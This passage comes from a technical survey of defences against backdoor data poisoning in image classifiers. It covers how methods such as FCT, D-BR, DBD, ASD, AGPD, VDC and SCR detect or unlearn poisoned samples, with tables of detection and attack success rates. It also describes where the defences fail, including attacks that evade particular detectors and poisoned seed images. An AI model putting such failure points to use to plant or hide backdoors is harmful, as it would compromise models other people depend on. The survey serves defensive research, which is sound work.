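Here a and b are the features of the two copies, and the sum runs over the features c of every copy in the training set except a. T is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity matter. The loss is small when a is much more similar to b than to the features of any other copy. The formula doesn't use labels, so training on a truck with a trigger and the label "bird" doesn't directly push the features of trucks towards those of birds.

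The defender also uses the labels for images in the clean subset. The loss treats copies of two different clean truck images much like two copies of the same image, so the model learns similar features for clean trucks. This stage takes 200 epochs.

The defender then keeps the feature extractor fixed and trains the final layer for 10 epochs with a mixed cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/|C|) Σ log p(y|x) over C + (λ/|P|) Σ log p(y|x) over P

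C is the subset sorted as clean, P is the subset sorted as poisoned, and p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to y, the label that came with image x. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the labels of the images in C. The second term has the opposite sign, so it falls as the network becomes less confident in the labels of the images in P. This stage does not use the uncertain images.

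The penalty's weight λ is only 0.001. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, which can't fall below zero, the penalty is the logarithm of a probability and has no lower limit, so it could dominate training if weighted heavily. When Chen and colleagues tried weights up to 1, accuracy tended to fall as the weight grew. Without the penalty, the attack success rate was higher.

### Which stage keeps the backdoor out

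A backdoor can enter a model through its features or its final layer. Chen and colleagues varied how they trained each part on CIFAR-10. ACC in the table is averaged over seven attacks, and all figures are percentages.

| Labels used for the features | Loss for the final layer | ACC | BadNets ASR | Blend ASR | SIG ASR | CL ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary, all samples | 84.7 | 2.6 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 10.8 |
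| None | Mixed | 84.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| All | Ordinary, all samples | 93.4 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| All | Mixed | 94.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| Clean subset only (D-ST) | Mixed | 91.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 |

Learning features without the labels isn't enough to stop every attack. With the ordinary loss, Blend and SIG still had attack success rates of about 99% or higher. Their triggers cover the whole image, and the features must retain enough of them for the final layer to connect them with the target class. The mixed loss cut both rates to zero with the features trained the same way.

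The mixed loss isn't enough either. When the feature extractor was trained with every label, the final layer could still block the dirty-label attacks, but the clean-label attacks SIG and CL succeeded almost every time. Chen and colleagues say the backdoor was already in the features. A likely reason this matters more for clean-label attacks is that triggered images end up close to clean images of the target class, so a final layer that has to label the clean images correctly would have trouble treating the triggered ones differently.

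D-ST uses only some of the labels. Its accuracy is about 2 percentage points lower than with every label and more than 7 points higher than with none.

### How D-BR repairs an existing model

D-BR starts with a model that the defender has trained normally on the whole poisoned set for 200 epochs. This is separate from the briefly trained model that supplies the FCT scores. The defender then alternates between two steps, each lasting one epoch:

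1. In the unlearning step, the defender minimises (1/|P|) Σ log p(y|x) over the subset sorted as poisoned.
2. In the relearning step, the defender minimises −(1/|C|) Σ log p(y|x) over the subset sorted as clean.

Chen and colleagues repeat this pair of steps 20 times. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to "bird" for a truck with a trigger. The logarithm of that probability is about −0.01. If unlearning lowers the probability to 0.10, the logarithm drops to about −2.3, and the loss falls with it. To reduce the loss this way, the network has to stop relying on the trigger, or at least stop connecting it with birds.

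Unlearning also makes the network less accurate on clean images, especially when the suspicious subset contains many of them. Relearning repairs this by training on clean images with their correct labels. In a 20-epoch comparison on the BadNets, Blend, SIG and CL attacks, unlearning alone lowered the ASR, but accuracy kept falling, so a defender would have to stop at the right moment. Relearning alone kept accuracy high but barely lowered the ASR. This makes sense because clean images of trucks don't contradict the rule that an image with the pattern is a bird. When Chen and colleagues alternated the two steps, the network settled at high accuracy and a low ASR.

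The unlearning loss pushes the network away from "bird" but not towards "truck". The network may learn the right answer from clean trucks during relearning, but a low ASR doesn't guarantee this. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues therefore also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. They found that defences generally recover the true class less well on datasets with more classes. Chen and colleagues report only ACC and ASR, so their results don't show how often D-BR recovers the right label.

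### Results in the 2022 tests

Chen and colleagues tested eight attacks, counting two versions of BadNets and two Blend overlays separately. They used ResNet-18 and poisoned 10% of the eligible classes. They tested SSBA only on the ImageNet subset, so they tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of small images in 100 classes. The table gives average percentages.

| Dataset | Attacks | Before repair: ACC / ASR | D-ST: ACC / ASR | D-BR: ACC / ASR |
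|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 92.46 / 97.29 | 91.66 / 1.21 | 92.42 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 74.43 / 99.77 | 67.79 / 0.05 | 73.36 / 0.07 |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 84.95 / 98.19 | Not tested | 83.03 / 0.02 |

D-BR looks better overall. On CIFAR-10, it barely lowers average accuracy and leaves every attack with a success rate of at most 0.76%. D-ST does nearly as well on CIFAR-10 but is more than 5 percentage points less accurate than D-BR on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that the clean subset has only about 100 images per class on CIFAR-100, compared with about 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

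D-ST also takes more computation because its supervised loss compares pairs of clean images, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the subset's size. Its advantage is that the final model never trains on the suspicious labels in the ordinary way, whereas D-BR has to remove a backdoor the model has already learned.

Chen and colleagues compared D-BR with five other ways to repair a model. On CIFAR-10, the other five left average attack success rates between 14% and 77%, even though four of them had access to 500 clean images. Plain fine-tuning on those images did worst, as expected from the relearning experiment.

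The gap may partly reflect the settings. ABL, which isolates samples whose loss is unusually low early in training and then unlearns them, had an average ASR of 25.8% in these tests. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports 2.1% for ABL over six attacks, after choosing the best setting for each attack. A real defender couldn't tune ABL this way without knowing the trigger. The attacks also differed. The 2022 comparison used the published settings, so it may be closer to practice, but it doesn't show how well the rival methods can work.

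### A good repair from a poor split

D-BR can reach a low ASR even when FCT detects poisoned samples poorly, so a low ASR is not evidence that FCT finds them accurately. On ResNet-50, FCT picked out poisoned samples no better than chance, but D-BR still cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 0%, with only a small loss of accuracy.

The few poisoned samples in the suspicious subset were apparently enough for the network to unlearn the trigger. The network also unlearned the correct labels of the many clean images there, but relearning from an almost entirely clean subset repaired most of that damage. D-ST was less successful on the same network, with an ASR of 5.9%.

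Results for the clean-label attacks are similar. Most of the samples that D-BR unlearned under SIG were also clean, yet the ASR fell to 0.24% and accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe their defences as robust to mistakes in the split, and suggest that the purity of the clean subset is the reason.

D-BR can still fail if the samples are split poorly. When Chen and colleagues replaced FCT with a score based on either feature spread or training loss, the final ASR was higher than the accuracy under the BadNets, Blend and CL attacks. With FCT, the ASR was below 0.5%. This could happen because a bad score puts poisoned samples into the clean subset, so that relearning strengthens the backdoor.

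A useful control would be to keep the clean subset that FCT selects but draw the suspicious subset at random. If D-BR still worked on a ResNet-18, FCT would be contributing mainly by finding clean samples rather than poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues don't report this test, but their ResNet-50 experiment happens to come close to it.

### DBD and a disagreement over whether it works

D-ST borrows its label-free training from DBD (decoupling-based backdoor defence), which Huang and colleagues built on their finding that poisoned samples don't form a separate cluster when the network learns without labels. DBD doesn't need FCT or any images known to be clean. It works as follows:

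1. The defender trains the feature extractor on all the images without their labels.
2. The defender freezes the extractor and trains the final layers on all the labelled samples. The loss is symmetric cross-entropy, which researchers developed for data with wrong labels.
3. The defender keeps the labels of the half of the samples with the lowest loss and removes the other labels. They then fine-tune the whole network with semi-supervised learning, in which the network's own guesses serve as labels for the unlabelled images.

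After step 1, a triggered truck should have truck-like features, so the label "bird" fits it badly and its loss is high. A poisoned bird in a clean-label attack is correctly labeled, so its loss wouldn't expose it. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, steps 1 and 2 alone cut the ASR of the label-consistent attack from 99.2% to 5.4%, so DBD doesn't depend entirely on the split.

The complete defence kept the ASR below 2% in every test on CIFAR-10 and an ImageNet subset. Poisoned samples made up 5% of the whole training set for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and 2.5% for the label-consistent attack. But when Chen and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 96.40%.

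The poisoning rate is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Chen and colleagues poisoned more samples in their dirty-label attacks, but Huang and colleagues report that DBD still prevented backdoors at a poisoning rate of 20%. In the 2022 comparison, the clean-label attack CL used fewer poisoned samples than in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and DBD still failed.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports another set of tests, which mostly support the original results:

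| CIFAR-10 attack | DBD's ASR in its own paper | In the 2022 comparison | In the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.96% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend (Hello Kitty) | 1.73% | 100% | 0.7% |
| CL | 0.01–0.34% | 99.87% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 0.39% | Not tested | 0% |
| Input-aware | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

For Blend, the results differ even before the samples are split. Using label-free features and an ordinary final layer, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 12.2%, while Chen and colleagues reported 99.99% with the same Hello Kitty picture. A stronger overlay or a less thoroughly trained extractor might explain the difference.

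The BadNets failure is harder to explain, because both groups had a low ASR at that point (5.2% and 2.6%). It must therefore have come from the split or the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the split, and say that symmetric cross-entropy probably failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

The 2022 comparison's result for DBD closely resembles an ablation in which Huang and colleagues deliberately used features trained with labels. Under BadNets, that version of DBD had an accuracy of 93.7% and an ASR of 100%, compared with 92.8% and 100% in the 2022 comparison. The resemblance doesn't prove that the comparison contained a mistake, and unfamiliarity with DBD seems an unlikely explanation because Baoyuan Wu co-wrote both papers. But D-ST's large margin over DBD is only weak evidence that D-ST is better.

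DBD fails against some attacks. In the later test, the ASR was 100% for the input-aware attack and about 100% for Blend on both traffic signs and an ImageNet subset. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* attributes the input-aware failure to step 2, which trains the final layers on the whole poisoned set and may introduce the backdoor there. The first row of the ablation table for D-ST fits this explanation well, since ordinary training of the final layer was enough to restore Blend and SIG.

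### ASD updates the split as it trains

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* proposes ASD (adaptively splitting dataset-based defence), which avoids DBD's risky step by never training the final model on all the labels at once. ASD starts with 10 clean images per class, called seed samples, and treats every other image as unlabelled. During training, it adds low-loss samples to the labelled pool, first class by class and then from the whole dataset.

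Selecting samples by low loss leaves out clean images that are hard to classify, because their losses are high, like those of poisoned samples. To separate the two, ASD trains a temporary copy of the network on the whole training set, with labels, for one epoch. The copy learns the trigger quickly, so the loss drops sharply on poisoned samples and less on hard clean images. The samples with the smallest drop go into the labelled pool, and the defender discards the copy. Without this stage, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 80%.

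ASD averaged 93.3% accuracy and a 1.1% attack success rate over six attacks, including the input-aware attack that defeated DBD. It took less than a quarter of DBD's training time. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 93.8%, so a defender who wrongly suspects an attack would lose little accuracy by using it.

ASD's weak point is its seed samples. With one clean image per class instead of ten, the ASR was about 99% for Blend and WaNet. With the full 100 seeds, ASD tolerated up to three poisoned ones, but four were enough for Blend and CL to succeed again. Seeds from another dataset also worked. With 100 ImageNet images and some extra initial training, ASD kept the ASR at or below 3.5% on four attacks.

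The low end of the FCT ranking could also supply the seeds. If it contains only a few poisoned samples, a random choice of ten per class is very unlikely to include four of them. Choosing seeds this way would remove the need for images known to be clean, but neither the FCT paper nor the ASD paper reports trying it.

ASD is still used for comparison. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) includes it among 11 defences and gives it 0.2% of the training data as seeds, which is again 100 images on CIFAR-10.

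### Changing the poisoning rate

The next table gives the ASR that remained in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with 5% and 20% of the eligible classes poisoned:

| Attack | D-ST at 5% | D-ST at 20% | D-BR at 5% | D-BR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 9.44% | 0.13% | 4.22% | 0.96% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 1.42% | 1.29% | 0.78% | 0.60% |
| Blend | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.49% | 7.42% |
| SIG | 0.63% | 0.19% | 0.75% | 0.44% |
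| Average | 2.87% | 0.40% | 2.06% | 2.36% |

The worst result is D-ST's on BadNets at the lower rate, where nearly one triggered image in ten still gets the target label. Chen and colleagues suggest that some clean images end up in the suspicious subset at this rate and harm the final model. This explanation for the ASR is doubtful because both defences did well under SIG with far more clean images in that subset. A few poisoned samples in the clean subset could have done more harm, but this can't be checked because the results at this rate don't include clean precision.

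BackdoorBench tests the defences over a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10% of the whole training set. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR remaining after D-ST, D-BR and DBD rises with the poisoning rate in most cases. They suggest that the filters miss more poisoned samples when there are more to find. D-ST showed the opposite trend on BadNets in the 2022 tests, although the two ranges only partly overlap.

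BackdoorBench isn't a fully independent check, because Baoyuan Wu also co-authored the papers on D-ST, D-BR and DBD. Independent tests of D-ST and D-BR seem to be rare. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, finds more generally that robustness declines as the poisoning rate rises, though not in a straight line. According to the review, protecting models consistently across poisoning rates without losing clean accuracy is an open challenge.

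The rising curves in BackdoorBench may reflect stronger attacks rather than worse filtering. The ASR of undefended models also rises with the poisoning rate, so a low ASR after defence at 0.1% may be due to an attack that was weak to begin with. To separate these causes, researchers would need to report how many poisoned samples ended up in the clean subset at each rate, along with the ASR before and after the defence.

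## Comparison with other detection methods across attack types

Any detector depends on an assumption about how poisoned samples differ from clean ones. FCT relies on rotation and translation damaging the trigger, while STRIP, SPC and MSPC rely on the trigger surviving an overlay or brightening. Most of the alternatives leave the images unaltered. They rely on poisoned samples forming their own cluster, being learned sooner than clean ones, having gradients that point in a different direction, or having labels that differ from an outside model's predictions.

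Published detection rates are comparable only within a study because they depend heavily on how much of the training set is poisoned. SCAn, a clustering method, found 99.2% of the samples poisoned by Adap-Blend when Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. It couldn't identify the target class when Yang, Huang and colleagues (*SCR*, 2026) poisoned 1% with the same attack.

### Separate clusters

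Spectral Signatures takes all the samples with one label and finds the direction in which their feature representations vary most. Each sample's score is

s(x) = [(f(x) − c) · v]²

Here c is the average feature representation for that label, and v is a unit vector in the direction of greatest variation. If the poisoned samples form their own cluster, v tends to point from one cluster to the other. The smaller cluster lies further from the average, so it gets the higher scores.

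This works badly when the clusters are about the same size. Suppose two tight clusters are 1 unit apart, and each sample's score is its squared distance from the average of all samples. With 450 poisoned images labeled "bird" and 5,000 real birds, the average is close to the real birds, so the poisoned samples score 0.84 and the real birds 0.007. With 4,500 poisoned samples, the average is almost halfway between the clusters, and the scores are 0.28 and 0.22. Ordinary variation between images would easily hide that difference.

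Tests in *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fit this calculation. With 0.9% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, Spectral Signatures found 82% of the poisoned images on average over six attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. With 9% poisoned, it found 60% and wrongly flagged 49%, not much better than discarding half the training set at random.

Activation Clustering has a similar weakness. It splits each class into two groups with K-means and uses the difference in their sizes to find the poison. In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it found none of the poison in any of the ten attacks with a single target class. They suggest that the poisoning rate was too high, and the arithmetic supports this, because about half the samples with the target label were poisoned. When they spread the poison over five target classes with a single trigger, the method found between 80%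 and nearly 100% of it.

SCAn and Beatrix use more detailed statistics. SCAn separates each feature vector into a part that identifies the class and a part that varies within it. It assumes this second part varies in much the same way in every class, and tests whether each class is better described as two groups than as one. Beatrix compares an image's Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features are active together, with those of clean images.

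With 10 clean images per class, SCAn found 87–100% of the poisoned images in nine of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested, and almost never flagged a clean image. It found none in the other three. One was CTRL, a clean-label attack whose poisoned samples don't separate from clean ones in feature space. The other two were all-to-all attacks, which leave no unpoisoned class for comparison. On average, Beatrix found only 24% of the poisoned images.

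FCT has less trouble with clusters of equal size because it doesn't use their sizes. It also doesn't need an unpoisoned class, which may be why Chen and colleagues' repair worked against an all-to-all attack.

### Samples the network learns early

ABL uses the training loss, −log p(y|x), from the first epochs. A backdoor is usually an easy rule to learn, so the loss on poisoned samples should fall first. To widen this gap, ABL uses local gradient ascent, which reverses the training step for any sample whose loss drops below a set level. Clean samples tend to stay near that level, while poisoned samples fall below it. The defender flags the samples with the lowest loss.

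In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ABL detected 90% of the poisoned samples under BadNets and 91% under SIG, but only 19% under WaNet and 0.1% under Adap-Blend. They attribute the low rates to networks needing more epochs to learn triggers that vary between images. This can't be the whole explanation, because ABL detected 94% of the WaNet samples on Tiny ImageNet. Perhaps clean images with 200 possible labels take so long to learn that even a slowly learned backdoor stands out.

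When Chen and colleagues replaced FCT in D-BR with other scores, the Spectral Signatures score and DBD's symmetric cross-entropy failed under most attacks. ABL's score was a reasonable substitute that gave a low ASR in most cases, but under Blend the ASR was still 24.72%.

The comparison favours FCT because every score was tested with FCT's usual cut-offs, 20% for clean samples and 5% for poisoned ones. D-BR also needs a score that identifies clean samples at one end of the ranking and poisoned ones at the other, whereas ABL and Spectral Signatures were designed mainly to find poisoned samples. Different cut-offs might have improved their results.

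Chen and colleagues report only the final accuracy and ASR for this test, so their results don't show whether another method's score failed because it missed the poison or because it let poison into the clean subset. For Spectral Signatures, the high poisoning rate in the dirty-label attacks may have affected the results more than either cut-off.

### Gradients that point in different directions

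Yuan and colleagues' method, AGPD (activation gradient based poisoned sample detection), uses gradients to measure how a network produces similar features for poisoned and clean images of the target class.

For an image x labelled "bird", the defender computes how much the network's score for "bird" would change if each channel of an intermediate layer changed slightly. Averaging over positions in the image gives a gradient vector g(x). The defender then compares it with the gradient of an image x₀ that is known to be a clean bird:

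cos θ(x) = g(x) · g(x₀) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x₀)‖)

The angles θ are similar within an unpoisoned class but spread out in the target class. AGPD measures the spread for every class in every layer, picks the layer where one class stands out most, and flags classes whose spread is far above the median.

Inside a flagged class, the defender finds the image x* whose gradient is furthest from that of x₀. Each image then gets a closeness score:

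s(x) = (1 − cos θ*(x)) / [(1 − cos θ*(x)) + (1 − cos θ(x))]

Here θ* is the angle to the gradient of x*. An image 10 degrees from the clean reference and 80 degrees from x* scores 0.98, while one with those angles swapped scores 0.02. The defender removes everything below 0.05, repeats the process on what remains, and then chooses the round at which the scores had settled.

In Yuan and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, AGPD detected 96.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones, averaged over twelve attacks. They poisoned 10% of the whole set for dirty-label attacks and 5% for clean-label attacks. AGPD also worked on all-to-all attacks, using a fixed threshold for cases where no class stands out. They compared AGPD with eight other methods, including STRIP but not FCT, SPC or MSPC.

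Yang and colleagues got worse results with mostly lower poisoning rates. AGPD averaged 71% on CIFAR-10 and found no poisoned images in three of four clean-label attacks. In two of those three, it flagged more clean images than the target class contained, so it must have selected unpoisoned classes.

### Labels that survive interference

Like brightening, Confusion Training tries to leave the trigger working, but it degrades the network's ability to recognize objects rather than the objects in the image. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that most detectors analyze the result only after the attack has succeeded, although the defender controls training and could intervene during it.

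The defender needs a small set of clean images, between about 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They give these images random labels and train the network on them alongside the suspect data, with much more weight on the random labels. Birds appear with labels such as "ship", "frog" and "truck", so the network can't learn what a bird looks like. None of these images carries the trigger, so the random labels don't contradict the link between the trigger and the label "bird". After training, the network gets most clean samples wrong but still predicts the given label for most poisoned ones, so the defender flags the samples whose given labels the network predicts.

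A network guessing at random among ten classes would still match a tenth of the labels, which may be one reason to repeat the procedure. Zhu and colleagues ran it for six rounds.

Given 2,000 clean images and a CIFAR-10 training set that was 9% poisoned, Confusion Training detected 97.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the clean ones. On two ImageNet subsets, it detected none of the WaNet poison. Yang and colleagues, who allowed it 300 clean images on CIFAR-10, found that it also missed all the Adap-Blend poison at a 1% poisoning rate. Adap-Blend makes the network's prediction depend on the object as well as the trigger, so Confusion Training may weaken the backdoor when it disrupts the network's ability to recognize objects.

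PSBD instead switches off neurons at random in the trained network, a technique called dropout, and measures how much the predictions shift. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it found over 90% of the poisoned images in nine of twelve attacks, but it wrongly flagged 11–26% of the clean images. It found only 2.6% of the poisoned images in the SIG attack. Neither Zhu and colleagues' comparison nor Yang and colleagues' includes IBD-PSC, which amplifies the network's parameters.

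### Asking a model that never saw the poison

A truck labelled "bird" is easy to catch for anyone who can recognise a truck. Zhu and colleagues' method, VDC (versatile data cleanser), leaves this job to a model that can answer questions about pictures:

1. ChatGPT writes questions for each label to which the answer should be yes. For "airplane", one is whether the object is designed to fly. The defender adds general requests to describe the image.
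2. InstructBLIP, a model that takes both images and text, answers the questions for every image.
3. VDC counts the answers that fit the label, using ChatGPT to judge the descriptions. If fewer than half fit, the defender removes the image.

VDC uses six questions per image, so CIFAR-10 requires 300,000 answers. It found 99.9% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 2.75% of the clean ones. The false positive rate was the same for every attack because VDC doesn't train on the suspect data, and the clean images receive the same questions however the attacker alters the others.

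VDC can't detect clean-label attacks, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because the poisoned images still match their labels. Their tests include SIG, but they add its stripes to images from other classes and change the labels, which makes it a dirty-label attack. VDC also flags ordinary labelling mistakes, which helps to clean a dataset but makes a flagged image weak evidence of an attack.

The quality of the outside model matters. Zhu and colleagues tried a simpler version of VDC with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. This version found only 28–52% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 with 9% of the set poisoned, and 4–13% on a set of ten dog breeds, where VDC found almost 99%.

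Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP more effectively by combining it with the suspect model. They compute the loss, −log p(y|x), under both models. If CLIP gives a truck a 1% chance of being a bird, the loss on the label "bird" is 4.6, compared with 0.1 for a real bird at 90%. A high CLIP loss therefore suggests a wrong label. For clean-label attacks, they follow ABL and look for samples on which the suspect model has an unusually low loss after five epochs.

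The defender then makes the model unlearn the suspicious samples while imitating CLIP's predictions on them. Xu and colleagues report an average ASR of 0.2% on CIFAR-10 across eleven attacks, including the clean-label ones. The defence still worked with a CLIP model that was only 7.5% accurate, and with one that was itself backdoored.

### Testing the FCT ranking by itself

Zhu and colleagues also tested the part of D-BR that sorts samples by FCT, without the repair. The share of samples to sort as poisoned usually has to be guessed, but they set it to the true poisoning rate. The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples found, followed by the percentage of clean samples wrongly flagged. The poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, and FCT used no clean images.

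| Attack (all dirty-label) | CIFAR-10, 9% | CIFAR-10, 0.9% | ImageNet-100, 9.9% | ImageNet-100, 0.99% | ImageNet-Dog, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.1 / 3.4 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 86.4 / 23.6 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 8.6 / 8.9 |
| Blend | 23.9 / 7.6 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 9.6 / 10.0 | 1.4 / 1.7 | 9.3 / 8.9 |
| SIG, relabelled | 94.4 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 76.1 / 15.1 | 0.0 / 2.0 | 10.8 / 9.2 |
| Trojan | 80.9 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 0.8 | 16.5 / 9.1 | 0.8 / 1.8 | 9.7 / 9.0 |
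| SSBA | 10.1 / 8.9 | 1.1 / 0.9 | 11.1 / 10.2 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 8.8 / 9.2 |
| WaNet | 10.2 / 8.9 | 1.3 / 0.9 | 10.1 / 9.9 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 8.5 / 9.1 |
| Average | 51.1 / 6.9 | 2.3 / 0.9 | 35.0 / 13.0 | 0.9 / 1.8 | 9.3 / 9.0 |

FCT did little better than chance on SSBA and WaNet, and on every attack on ImageNet-Dog, since a random 9% of the images would include about 9% of the poison. At the lower poisoning rates, it found almost none of the poison. On CIFAR-10 with 9% poisoned, Confusion Training averaged 97.9% and SCAn 95.5%, though both used 2,000 clean images.

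These results are much worse than Chen and colleagues' own. In their tests on Blend, nearly all of the 2,500 samples with the highest FCT were poisoned. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the top 4,500 included only about 1,080 poisoned samples. Zhu and colleagues' ranking must have been worse, because the top 4,500 samples in the same ranking would include all the poisoned samples in the top 2,500. They used a faint overlay, with only 10% of the Hello Kitty picture mixed in, and may have trained the scoring network differently.

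ImageNet-Dog may also be hard because all ten of its classes are dogs, and FCT works best when a sample's true class is far from the target class. The set has only 8,000 training images, so a run of 2 epochs would train the network much less than on CIFAR-10. With very little poison, a short run might not plant the backdoor at all.

Some of the false positive rates are inconsistent with the stated cut-off. If the defender flags exactly as many samples as the attacker poisoned, the number of false alarms must equal the number of misses. Under Trojan on CIFAR-10, FCT missed about 860 samples, so the false positive rate should be 1.9%, but the study reports 10.3%. The rates for BadNets and SIG have the same problem. If FCT flagged more samples than the cut-off allows, its detection rates are also higher than they would be at that cut-off.

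When Zhu and colleagues deleted the flagged samples from the CIFAR-10 set with 9% poisoning and retrained, the average attack success rate (ASR) was still 96%. Even for SIG, where FCT found 94% of the poison, the roughly 250 samples it missed were enough for an ASR of almost 100%.

Baoyuan Wu co-wrote both the FCT paper and the VDC paper, so this isn't an independent test, although he would have little reason to make his own earlier method look bad. Xu and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the FCT paper, tested D-BR as a complete defence on CIFAR-10. It left an ASR of 1.5% under BadNets, 0% under Blend, 1.7% under CL and 3.0% under SSBA, but 49.6% under SIG, 60.2% under WaNet and 98.3% under CTRL. The ASR averaged 46.1% over eleven attacks, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.2%.

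D-BR may also not need a good ranking to reach its low ASR under SSBA. The SIG result conflicts with the 0.24% that Chen and colleagues reported. This may be because Xu and colleagues left out the fine-tuning with the intra-class loss, but the omission should also have hurt the result for CL.

Even with D-BR, GCB had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. GCB changes labels without changing any images, so it adds no pattern that a rotation could damage.

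### Residuals against clean references

Most clustering methods compare each sample with its class as a whole, so a clean but unusual image of a bird can look suspicious. Yang and colleagues' semantic counterfactual residualization (SCR) builds a separate comparison for each sample. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect set and records each image's activations h(x) in a late layer. The defender also needs clean images, 30 per class by default.

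For each suspect bird, SCR looks for the mixture of clean birds that resembles it most. It picks weights aⱼ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that minimise

‖h(x) − Σ aⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖a‖²

Here hⱼ is the activation vector of clean bird j, and the second term penalizes mixtures that rely on just one or two birds. The residual r(x) is what remains after subtracting the best mixture.

A large residual is only weak evidence of poisoning, because 30 reference birds can't represent every pose and background. But the residuals of unusual clean birds should point in many directions, while a trigger should shift the residuals of poisoned birds in the same direction. SCR therefore treats the residuals in each class as coming from two groups, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u, and estimates u. If one class has a much larger shift than the others, SCR projects its residuals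 onto the direction of u and flags samples that lie further along it than expected from the clean references.

Both parts of this test are necessary. When Yang and colleagues used the size of the residual instead of its direction, the share of poisoned images detected on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70.2%. When they skipped the comparison between classes, SCR wrongly flagged 47% of the clean images, up from 2%.

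The next table compares SCR with five other detection methods on CIFAR-10, using Yang and colleagues' results. It gives the percentages of poisoned images detected and clean images wrongly flagged. Every method had access to 30 clean images per class, and the poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set. A dash means that SCAn failed to identify the target class.

| Attack type | Attack and rate | PSBD | SCAn | Beatrix | AGPD | Confusion Training | SCR |
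|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | BadNets, 1% | 100 / 11.3 | – | 62.4 / 3.9 | 70.8 / 0.0 | 95.2 / 4.0 | 98.2 / 1.0 |
| Blended | Blend, 1% | 91.8 / 21.3 | 96.4 / 0.0 | 96.2 / 4.7 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.1 |
| Clean-label | SIG, 1% | 2.6 / 19.3 | – | 99.4 / 2.7 | 100 / 11.6 | 99.4 / 3.3 | 100 / 1.7 |
| Clean-label | CL, 1% | 95.8 / 21.9 | – | 100 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 15.7 | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.5 |
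| Sample-specific | SSBA, 5% | 100 / 13.5 | 95.9 / 0.0 | 87.9 / 3.2 | 98.4 / 0.0 | 98.2 / 1.9 | 100 / 1.4 |
| Warped | WaNet, 5% | 99.0 / 22.7 | 90.0 / 0.0 | 58.4 / 4.6 | 99.2 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 3.2 | 99.9 / 1.4 |
| Built to mix features with clean ones | Adap-Blend, 1% | 90.4 / 21.5 | – | 40.8 / 3.7 | 97.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 5.6 | 98.6 / 3.6 |

None of the other methods does well on every attack, and no single ranking of the attacks by difficulty holds for all the methods. AGPD copes with Adap-Blend but misses all the CL poison, while Confusion Training detects CL poison but does poorly on Adap-Blend. Beatrix and AGPD do worse on a patch trigger, which a person can easily see, than on Blend at the same poisoning rate.

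SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned samples in all 30 of Yang and colleagues' tests, which also covered CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Its advantage in false positive rate is less consistent. Under Adap-Blend on Tiny ImageNet, it wrongly flagged 0.30% of the clean images, compared with 33.43% for AGPD. On CIFAR-10, AGPD had the lower false positive rate.

In the CIFAR-10 test with Adap-Blend, SCR's false positive rate of 3.6% means that it flagged about 1,770 clean images along with 493 poisoned ones, so only 22% of the flagged samples were poisoned. If all the flagged samples were in the target class, the defender would lose about a third of that class's clean images.

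This probably matters less than missed poison. When Yang and colleagues deleted the samples SCR flagged and retrained, the average ASR was below 1% on all three datasets, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a model trained on unpoisoned data. SCR flagged no samples in unpoisoned training sets, whereas a fixed FCT cut-off always flags some.

SCR is designed for attacks with a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class could have a similar shift, so none would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave settings with several target classes to future work.

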